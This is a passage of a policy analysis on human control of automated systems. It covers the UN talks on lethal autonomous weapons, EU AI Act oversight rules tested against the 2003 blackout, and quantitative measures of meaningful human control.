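| Use only against military objects | A summer draft had already removed it, according to the ICRC |
| Legal review of significant modifications | Missing from the final report, according to France |

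France's list comes from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting held a week after the experts finished. At the same meeting, Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on applying human judgement in practice, while Italy said the report still contained measures to put the concepts into action. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final version also dropped references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Its list of losses does not include deactivation or the limits on time and area, which may well have survived. But the list also leaves out the rule on mission parameters, so it is only weak evidence that they did.

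Some delegates thought a limit on the number of engagements was redundant because the text already mentioned the scale of an operation. Norway disagreed, arguing that a weapon stays closer to its commander's intent if it must stop for a new authorisation after a set number of attacks. Limits on time and area do not require such a stop. If one attack in twenty hits the wrong object, a swarm that makes 50 attacks in its permitted hour will make 2.5 such errors on average. If it must stop after five attacks, it will make an average of 0.25 errors before a person reviews the results and decides whether to continue.

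The rule on mission parameters would have prohibited a weapon from significantly changing its own task without human involvement. Officers who used Lavender in Gaza said that people lowered its threshold, but a weapon that learns during a mission might lower such a threshold by itself. Israel opposed a strict rule because a lawful system might update itself within limits that engineers had set in advance, and it proposed forbidding only changes that would violate international humanitarian law. This would permit useful adjustments, but a commander may not discover that a change was unlawful until after the attack.

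Governments also disagreed over whether the listed measures were mandatory. Israel and Canada treated them as tools for states to choose from according to context, while the ICRC said all of them were necessary, though the details could vary. Norway called the chair's wording "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped the group reach consensus, but it leaves unclear whether an officer must set a time limit.

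### Weapons that become autonomous by degrees

The UN definition covers only the last steps of gradual delegation. The table applies the definition to a weapon that changes in the same way as the pipeline software, assuming that people have not chosen a specific group of targets themselves.

| How the weapon works | Is it a LAWS? |
|---|---|
| Software marks possible targets, and a person chooses one and fires | No |
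| Software proposes a target but has no means of firing until a person approves | Probably not |
| The same, but operators can switch off the approval step | Probably, in the chair's reading |
| Software fires after thirty seconds unless a person vetoes the attack | Yes, because nobody has to intervene |
| Software fires immediately | Yes |

A weapon therefore comes under the text when its operator goes from approving attacks to vetoing them. The capability test may bring it in earlier, since a weapon whose approval step is only a software setting can already attack without approval. A government could reply that a system is capable only of what its present configuration allows. The chair's statement suggests otherwise, but it did not address software settings specifically. To be sure that a weapon stays outside the definition, its manufacturer would have to build the approval step into the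 hardware, which would also make the step harder to remove quietly.

Decision-support systems such as Lavender fall outside the definition because they cannot engage a target themselves. The definition depends only on whether a person intervenes, so an approval after twenty seconds counts as much as one after twenty hours. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition. With a system like Lavender, the software may do most of the selecting while an officer formally completes it.

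International humanitarian law still applies to those attacks, but an army's use of such software falls outside the more specific guidance, including the December draft's call for measures against automation bias. The draft addressed that bias only in lethal autonomous weapons systems, although people who approve a machine's recommendations all day are the most likely to suffer from it.

SIPRI (2025) recommends that states consider a separate international process for decision-support systems. Such a process would let states discuss the quality of approvals directly. But the talks on LAWS took more than a decade to produce a non-binding text, and a new process would start with less agreement on its subject. If the group had instead widened the definition of LAWS to cover these systems, it would probably have lost its consensus.

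The missing rule on modifications matters more for gradual delegation than the definition's limits do. The December draft would have had states review any change that significantly affected how an existing LAWS identifies, selects or engages targets. An army that shortened a veto window from thirty seconds to half a second would probably have had to ask its lawyers whether the weapon was still lawful. The United States acknowledged after the session that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modifications, and wants the next round of talks to address this.

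### Binding rules or existing law

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC argues for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that they would spread to police forces and criminals. The proposed treaty would allow other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These remain military targets, whereas a bus that carried troops in the morning may be taking children home in the afternoon.

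Austria argues that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues that timing matters because armies will be reluctant to give up weapons they have already built into their plans.

Russia replies that existing law fully covers these weapons, that the weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. Israel also considers existing law sufficient, and thinks the law should require a lawful result without prescribing how people reach the decision. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and Washington sought flexibility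 on human judgement.

These governments still had reasons to accept a non-binding text. Before the session, Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) suggested that opponents of a treaty might, like its supporters, want a consensus. Agreement keeps the subject in a forum where opponents have a veto, and Russia has said that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive.

Türkiye set out the narrowest reading a few hours before the group adopted the report. It said the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It read "must" throughout the draft as repeating duties that a state already had. It also said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

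Türkiye is right that a non-binding report cannot create legal duties by itself. But the ICRC says that the rules of war already require users to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons, and that human control follows from this. Israel disagrees that the law requires a human determination for each use. A text that both can accept does not settle this disagreement about existing law.

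A treaty could settle the question for the states that joined. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2021 that governments had agreed to ban landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, without waiting for consensus there. But the United States and Russia never joined either ban. South Africa and South Korea, which disagree on other points, warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A treaty without the main military powers would not restrain the armies most likely to use these weapons soon, though it might discourage other countries from buying them.

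### Two more years

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the final year. Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft in September 2025. In December the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution calling for the elements to be completed "with a view to future negotiation". A year after the September count, Human Rights Watch put the number of states ready to negotiate at 76, including 70 CCW members, or 55 per cent of the CCW's membership. That majority is not enough to open negotiations, because the CCW does not make such decisions by vote.

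The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

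The new mandate gives the expert group two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the group may also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to binding law was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. One campaigner described the result as "pushing the can down the road", according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

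This mandate improves on the ten days of talks that states agreed in 2021, because the group now has an agreed text to start from and an instrument to produce. It is also close to what the United States requested in September, which was a mandate of several years with more time for legal and technical work. The group still decides by consensus, so the states that kept "negotiate" out of the mandate can also keep binding rules out of the result. Meanwhile, armies can keep fielding autonomous weapons. Without a treaty, the group would be most useful if it restored the rules on modifications and mission parameters, because governments that oppose new law could still adopt both as good practice.

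### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed states have made a few narrower promises. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political and neither provided for inspections nor defined control. Both governments gave up little by making it, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. It still matters because it is public, and either government would find it embarrassing to break.

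The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a much wider promise, to keep people in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision. Control over the informing steps matters because a president with a few minutes to respond to an attack depends on what the warning system reports. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which called for human control over those systems. The United States and Russia voted against it.

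An incident from 1983 shows why the wider promise matters. Soviet warning satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that an attack would begin with so few and correctly reported a false alarm. He had no authority to launch anything, so a country could automate his job and still keep Biden and Xi's promise. Software that compared the satellite data with ground radar might have rejected the alarm faster than Petrov did. But if it had accepted the alarm, the leader with the authority to order a launch would have had only minutes to find the mistake.

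## The European Union's AI Act: human oversight of power, water and traffic systems

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, is legally binding, unlike the UN text on autonomous weapons. It sets out what people must be able to do when AI helps to run a power grid, a waterworks or a city's traffic lights. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Patriot and Lavender would fall outside it. If a grid company adopts software first written for an army, the Act covers the civilian use.

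### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under point 2 of Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or electricity, gas, heating and water supplies. According to Recital 55 in the Act's preamble, they are included because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale. The recital describes safety components as systems that "directly protect" the infrastructure or people's health and safety.

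The word "directly" excludes many systems. In May 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the guidelines exclude software that only improves performance, efficiency or cost, and software used solely for cybersecurity. A system also counts as high-risk only if the company using it has been designated a "critical entity" by its government. The same program could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one.

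The table gives some of the draft's examples, from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a data centre | Predicting the load on a network |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic without changing the signals |
| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in a water system | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
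| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Warning a control centre of a likely outage |

Most of the AI that telephone companies are introducing would probably fall outside the high-risk class, because it optimises their networks. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the guidelines will not be binding even in their final form.

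### A later start, and an exemption for older systems

The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. One reason was a lack of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had finished only one standard, on quality management. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed, so the rules will apply whether or not the other standards are ready.

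Systems already in use on that date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Utilities keep control software for many years, so the exemption could last a long time.

It also fits badly with delegation by small steps. Suppose a private grid company installs software in 2027 that recommends which lines to disconnect. In 2029 the company changes a setting so that the software disconnects lines unless an operator objects. The company could argue that this is not a major design change, even though it greatly changes the operator's role.

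### Duties of the provider and the operator

Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a design that people can "effectively" oversee while the system is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

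- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

The last item is better than a plain off switch because it makes the provider think about what happens after somebody presses the button. The article sets no minimum time for a veto. People arguably can't oversee a system effectively if they have only half a second to veto its actions, but a regulator would have to make that argument.

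The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

A utility can suspend an AI system only if it can run the grid without that system, but Article 26 does not require proof of this beforehand. It also leaves companies free to organise their own staff, so it does not limit how many systems one person may oversee. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, critical infrastructure is exempt from a further duty to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

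The strictest rule in Article 14 covers AI that identifies people remotely from a face or other physical trait. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. No such rule applies to cutting off a district's electricity. Waiting for a second person to confirm could take too long in an emergency, but many grid decisions, such as when to reconnect a repaired line, allow time for it.

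### The blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, Canada, lost power. In April 2004, a joint task force of the two governments published its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada*. It traced the start of the blackout to northern Ohio, where the alarm software in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy had failed.

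That software was not AI, and European law would not have applied in Ohio, so this is a hypothetical test of Article 14. The case is still useful because the task force established almost minute by minute what the operators knew.

Substations constantly send readings to the control room. Alarm software compares them with set limits and alerts the operators when a line disconnects or a voltage falls too low. If the software fails, the operators have to look through the readings themselves, and they will do that only if they know it has failed.

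| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls, and nobody in the control room notices |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility calls about a line that briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy's operators have had no alarm |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails, and a backup takes over with the same stalled program |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | A major line sags into a tree and disconnects |
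| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main server but do not ask the operators whether the alarms work; they do not |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines touch trees and disconnect |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the technicians that something is badly wrong with the computers |
| 16:06 | Another major line disconnects under the extra load, and the failure spreads out of control |
| 16:13 | The cascade is essentially over |

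The first three major lines to fail were all carrying less than their rated load. They failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

The operators could still have changed the outcome, because most of the control system was still collecting valid data and could switch equipment. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 could have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2.4 per cent of the 61,800 megawatts that customers eventually lost. The operators had almost two hours to act after the alarms stalled, and an hour after the first major line failed, but for most of that time they did not know there was an emergency.

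### Article 14 applied to the failed alarms

Understanding the software's limits and having a duty to monitor it for faults would have helped most. FirstEnergy's operators took silent alarms to mean that the grid was healthy, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty trusted a position alarm that could not sound. Knowing that alarm software can stall would have given them a reason to check it, but no sign that it had stalled that afternoon. The task force noted that such a system can be set up to warn operators when it fails, and that FirstEnergy's was not. Article 14 would let a provider build in such a warning and, read strictly, would require it.

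Awareness of automation bias might also have helped. Callers from neighbouring utilities and a nuclear plant reported odd readings, but the operators gave the calls too little weight because their own screens showed no trouble.

The duty to enable people to interpret output correctly would have done little, because the alarm software was producing no output, and so there was no wrong recommendation to override. The operators could have disregarded the software and read the raw data, but they first needed a reason to do so. A stop button would not have helped, because the program had already stopped. The operators needed to disconnect customers, which requires control over the grid rather than the software.

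The ability to switch a tool off did some harm that day. While fixing a data problem, an engineer at the Midwest's regional grid coordinator turned off the automatic runs of a program that models the state of the grid, then forgot to turn them back on. This helped keep the program out of action for much of the afternoon, so the coordinator, which was best placed to warn FirstEnergy, could not see the danger clearly.

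Even operators who knew the facts might have hesitated. Cutting off 1,500 megawatts means blacking out hundreds of thousands of homes and businesses to prevent something that may not happen. The task force recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation when they do this under approved guidelines. Article 14 contains no such protection, though the "authority" and "support" that Article 26 requires could include it.

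All this assumes that a modern AI version of the software would be high-risk, and the Commission's examples for electricity leave that in doubt. The Commission lists software that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability as high-risk, but it puts software that warns a control centre of a likely outage outside the rules, partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. In 2003, however, the problem was a missing warning. The Commission recognises that danger for bridges, where it classes software that detects overweight loads as high-risk because a failure could leave people on a bridge that is about to collapse. The same reasoning should apply to a grid whose operators depend on their alarms.

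The strongest argument for the Commission's position is that a warning program is often only one of several precautions. FirstEnergy, however, relied on its alarms because its control room had no independent display that would have shown the lost lines at a glance. The final guidelines would be clearer if they included a test of whether operators would still notice an emergency without the software.

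### What the security agencies recommend

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, led by CISA in the United States and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance covers the use of AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as valves, generators and dams. Germany and the Netherlands also signed it, so two EU governments already recommend measures that go beyond Article 14.

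| Subject | Agencies' guidance | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI at all | Consider first whether established technology would do | No requirement |
| Approval of actions | Limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop | No general requirement for approval |
| Chatbot-style language models | Almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions | No rule for particular kinds of model |
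| Failure | Fall back to conventional automation or manual operation | A stop that leaves the system in a safe state |
| Skill | Keep up manual skills, and check AI against other sensors or human senses | Understanding of the system and awareness of over-reliance |

The guidance would have been more useful to FirstEnergy than Article 14. It tells companies to include in their emergency procedures the ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass it. It also recommends that suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and that operators control when AI features are switched on.

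CISA also warns about false alarms and wants companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones. Software that checks a grid every minute and raises a false alarm in one check in a thousand would produce about 43 false alarms in a 30-day month. If the grid has one real emergency in that time, operators will learn that 43 out of 44 alarms are false. Even operators who understand the software perfectly may still respond slowly to the real one.

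Keeping a person in the loop can make the response to a failure too slow. The 2003 cascade took about seven minutes, and much of the damage happened within seconds, too fast for operators in any control room to respond. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, recommend full automation for tasks that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds or preventing cascading failures. They would require human approval for decisions such as how to restore service. They also point out that the AI Act does not prohibit fully automated operation.

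Automation of this kind could have helped in 2003, because equipment that cuts off some customers when the voltage falls too low works even if no operator hears an alarm. Engineers would have decided beforehand when it should act and whom it should disconnect, so people would have had more control over the outcome than they did that afternoon. The equipment need not use AI. Fixed rules that engineers can test are probably better for the fastest actions, with AI only advising on slower ones. That division would satisfy both the agencies and Sharma and Pursiainen in most cases.

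### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has argued against laws like Article 14. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws. The first is that people generally cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. The second is that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems, because officials can adopt the systems believing that a person will catch the mistakes. This also makes it easier for vendors and agencies to avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

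An accident under the AI Act could easily follow this pattern. The provider could show that it had built a stop button and written a manual, and the utility could show that it had appointed a trained overseer. Most of the blame might then fall on the overseer, who had a few minutes to deal with dozens of alarms on one screen.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. For a power grid, a regulator might have to do part of that review in private, since the details could help an attacker.

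Article 14 requires more than the presence of a person. A system that nobody can effectively oversee breaks the law, even if it has many controls. The Act also requires accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 is meant particularly for risks that remain after the other safeguards are applied. Without Article 14, utilities would probably still buy AI, but with worse displays and fewer ways to intervene.

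Green's evidence also comes largely from decisions about individuals, such as judges using risk scores, where the right decision is often hard to establish. Control rooms offer better evidence because engineers know afterwards whether a line was overloaded, and they can rehearse failures on a simulator.

This reply is a sound reading of the law, but much depends on enforcement. Providers of AI for infrastructure may assess their own compliance without an outside body, and the standard meant to define effective oversight is among those still unfinished. If it requires only manuals, training certificates and a stop button, Green will have been right about the Act. A better standard would require evidence from real operators, for example from a test that freezes a simulator's alarms without warning and times how long a crew takes to notice.

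## Measuring how much control a person has

A regulator who wants evidence of effective oversight first has to decide what to measure. Checking that an operator has an "approve" button is easy but shows only nominal control. Researchers have tried to measure whether a system responds to the right people's reasons, how much an operator changes the outcome, how much control she feels she has, and how many of the machine's mistakes she catches. An operator can do well on one measure and badly on another.

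### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats had argued for years about meaningful human control of weapons without agreeing on what makes control meaningful. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires its behaviour and possible effects to be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it.

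*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares tracking to the way mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature but not to humidity. Similarly, a weapon that tracked its commander's reasons would not fire if refugees entered the target area, because her reasons for attacking would no longer apply.

Tracking does not require anybody to intervene. An automatic brake tracks a driver's wish not to hit the car in front, even though it acts without her. The officers of the Royal Majesty could take the wheel at any time, but for more than a day their ship followed a course that none of them wanted.

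The two conditions are hard to turn into a test. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask who the relevant person is, and whether a machine must be able to recognise a moral reason. They propose four properties that designers can work towards. The table matches each property with an earlier case in which it was arguably missing.

| Property | What it requires | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral domain | Designers define where the system can and ought to operate, and it stays there | Patriot crews used a protocol designed for heavy missile attacks in a sky full of friendly aircraft |
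| Compatible representations | People and machine have pictures of the situation that fit together | The Royal Majesty's officers thought they were reading a satellite position |
| Responsibility that matches ability and authority | People answer only for what they are able and allowed to control | The operator on duty for Starlink 44 could order it to move but did not know the risk had grown |
| Links to people who know they are responsible | Each of the machine's actions connects to a person's action | In Hawley's account, an officer ordered Patriot launchers to ready without realising that one would fire |

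The first property goes beyond the usual engineering practice of listing the conditions in which a machine works. A person can use a hammer as a weapon but ought not to, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to distinguish in the same way between what software can be used for and what it ought to be used for. The properties make a useful checklist, but they do not provide a number that a regulator could compare from year to year.

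### The human share of the outcome

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed such a number in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They separate a person's assigned duties from her causal responsibility, which is her actual contribution to what happens. They estimate causal responsibility by asking how uncertain the outcome remains for someone who already knows everything the machine did. If no uncertainty remains, her causal responsibility is zero.

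The model measures uncertainty as entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each possible value x of a variable X, and the sum covers all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 98 per cent of the time has 0.14 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows another variable, Y, is the conditional entropy:

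H(X/Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x/y) log₂ p(x/y)

Human responsibility for an outcome Z is then the share of its entropy that the machine's part leaves unexplained:

Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The terms Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. The result ranges from 0, when the machine's part fully determines the outcome, to 1, when the outcome is independent of the machine.

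Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon that classifies each object as a target or not and leaves the final choice to an operator. Y is now the machine's classification and X is the operator's choice. Because her choice settles the outcome, X can replace Z:

Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y) / H(Z) = H(X/Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the two taken together.

For example, a machine recommends action in half of all cases, and the operator departs from its recommendation 2 per cent of the time in each direction. She therefore also acts in half of all cases, so H(X) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the only uncertainty is whether this is one of her rare departures:

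H(X/Y) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14

Her share is about 0.14. If she departed from the recommendation 20 per cent of the time, it would be about 0.72.

The score is a share of uncertainty, not of decisions. The operator who scores 0.14 changes only 2 per cent of outcomes, so a manager who read the score as 14 per cent of outcomes would overestimate the operator's influence sevenfold.

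### Influence without judgement

An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, 1, because nothing the machine does helps predict her choice. If she instead always does the opposite of what the machine recommends, she scores 0, even though she reverses every outcome, because the machine's output predicts her choice perfectly.

The score also does not measure whether corrections are right. Suppose the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of its recommendations, whether to act or not to act. An operator who overrides exactly those cases removes every error and scores 0.14. An operator who overrides 2 per cent of cases at random gets the same score but nearly doubles the error rate, to 3.9 per cent.

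The measure gives little weight to rare interventions. An operator who departs from the machine once in a thousand cases scores about 0.01, even if that one departure prevents a disaster. Many safety systems keep a person in place for such cases, so a low average does not show that the operator's role is useless.

The model also leaves out time. An operator who must approve each attack (in the loop) and one who can only veto it (on the loop) can receive the same score, since each has the final word. Douer and Meyer infer that the difference between the two arrangements is sometimes smaller than people think. This is correct if the operator always has time to respond. If she does not, an attack that needs her approval does not happen, while one she can only veto goes ahead.

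Finally, the method assumes that people and machines behave the same way throughout the period it covers. Learning and fatigue both break that assumption. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at intervals, which would at least show whether an operator's influence was shrinking.

### How large the share should be

The model can also estimate the share of an ideal operator, who knows how good the machine is, has information the machine lacks, and combines the two perfectly. Her share depends mainly on sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from something that resembles one. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice hers, her ideal share falls below 20 per cent. If it is less than a third of hers, she should rely almost entirely on her own judgement.

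How much an operator should rely on software depends on her values as well as her ability. If she fears killing civilians much more than the software's designers did, she should rely on it less, even if it recognises targets better than she does. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, a large difference of this kind raises her ideal share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. If a commander lowers the score at which software marks someone as a target, reviewers who have not changed their own standards should therefore override it more often.

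Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a person in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because the person may bear the blame for outcomes they barely influence. They also predict that future weapons will almost certainly outperform people at tasks such as telling combatants from civilians, but this prediction is not a result of the model. If it is wrong, the ideal human share will be much larger.

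### Experiments with rectangles

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. They asked 60 students to play factory inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle on a screen and had to decide whether it came from a batch of longer, defective items or a batch of shorter, intact ones. The two batches overlapped in length, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green square showed what an automatic system had concluded.

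Half the students had an easy version of the task, in which an ideal inspector working alone would be right about 87 per cent of the time. The other half had a hard version, in which that figure was about 69 per cent. Each student made 100 decisions with each of two systems, one about 87 per cent accurate and the other about 69 per cent, and only the last 50 decisions with each system counted.

| Student's task | System | Ideal human share | Measured human share |
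|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The students with the hard task and the strong system had almost four times their ideal influence, because they overestimated their own ability. Their combined performance with the system was equivalent to being right about 84 per cent of the time, when they could have reached 87 per cent by always following it.

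A second experiment, with 30 more students, repeated that condition and found nearly the same share, 43 per cent. The students also used an equally sensitive system set to avoid missing defects, which meant it gave many false alarms. The model predicted a share of 73 per cent with this system, and the students took 85 per cent.

These results are good evidence that delegation can improve outcomes. A rule that required inspectors to have a large influence would have let more mistakes through. The students had a fairly accurate sense of how much they contributed, although they based it more on how good the system seemed than on their actual influence.

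The experiments are less informative about control rooms and targeting cells. The students learned after each decision whether they had been right, while an analyst who approves a strike may never find out. The system's accuracy also stayed constant, so the students never had to notice a reliable system starting to fail. They trusted the strong system too little, which is the opposite of the automation bias that worries many critics of military AI.

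### Judging a single decision

An average over many cases is little help in an inquiry into one accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) opens with the case of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorised deals. The bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Whether he should have resigned depends partly on how reasonable it was to ignore that warning, since such systems produce many false alarms.

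They propose two measures for such cases. One estimates where the person's beliefs came from. It compares what she concluded from all her information with what she would have concluded from the machine's information alone or from her own alone. The score is 0 if her own observations added nothing, 1 if the machine's information added nothing, and 0.5 if both led to the same conclusion.

The other measure rates how reasonable her action was:

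Rsnble(xₛ) = e^U(xₛ/xₐ) / e^U(xₛ*/xₐ)

Here U(xₛ/xₐ) is the expected value of the action she chose, given what the available information should have led her to believe, and xₛ* is the best action open to her. The best action scores 1. An action worth one unit less scores 0.37, and one worth three units less scores 0.05.

This measure adds some of the judgement missing from the original model. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could score highly, given what their display showed, but that would not excuse the people who designed the display or the training.

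The score depends on the units, which is a serious problem. If an investigator multiplies all the values by ten, a shortfall of one unit becomes ten, and the score for the same action falls from 0.37 to 0.00005. Someone also has to put a value on an allied aircrew and on the soldiers at the radar. An inquiry could still use the measure to make its assumptions explicit, but a court should not give the result much weight.

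### Feeling in control of a car

Asking operators whether they feel in control would be much simpler. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested how well such feelings match behaviour in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They put 24 people aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers, in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back.

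The car held 50 kilometres an hour on a two-lane road, and the participants overtook slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. After one manual drive, each person made four drives in each of two automated modes. In shared control, the driver and the automation applied force to the wheel simultaneously. In traded control, the automation stopped applying force when the driver pushed hard enough, then gradually took over again after the driver had relaxed for a second.

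On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit him if the driver had not intervened. Afterwards, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. George and colleagues based five of the statements on three of the four design properties, leaving out the moral domain because it was the same in both modes.

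Participants drove better on several measures under shared control. They reacted sooner to the failure, used less force and stayed further in time from a collision. They also intervened more often. But the researchers detected reactions and interventions differently in the two modes, so those two comparisons are less certain. Participants also rated shared control higher for control, understanding, cooperation, safety and trust, though George and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory.

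The link between feelings and behaviour was weak. Only one of 15 predicted relationships was confirmed, which was that drivers who fought the automation for the wheel were less likely to say that it understood them. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly reported more control. Complacency might explain this, but drivers using shared control both reacted faster and gave higher ratings than those in the other mode, which does not fit that explanation. Drivers who react late may also have to make bigger corrections, which could feel more like being in charge. The result could also be due to chance, because 15 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold will produce 0.75 false positives on average if no relationships exist.

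The car was following a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, and did not understand anyone. George and colleagues suggest that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to make drivers feel that they and the car understand each other. That would make a car more pleasant to use, but it would also let a manufacturer raise the car's ratings for perceived control without giving the driver any more actual control.

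Drivers felt responsible in both modes, apparently because the instructions had told them they were. People may therefore accept responsibility for a machine whether or not they can control it.

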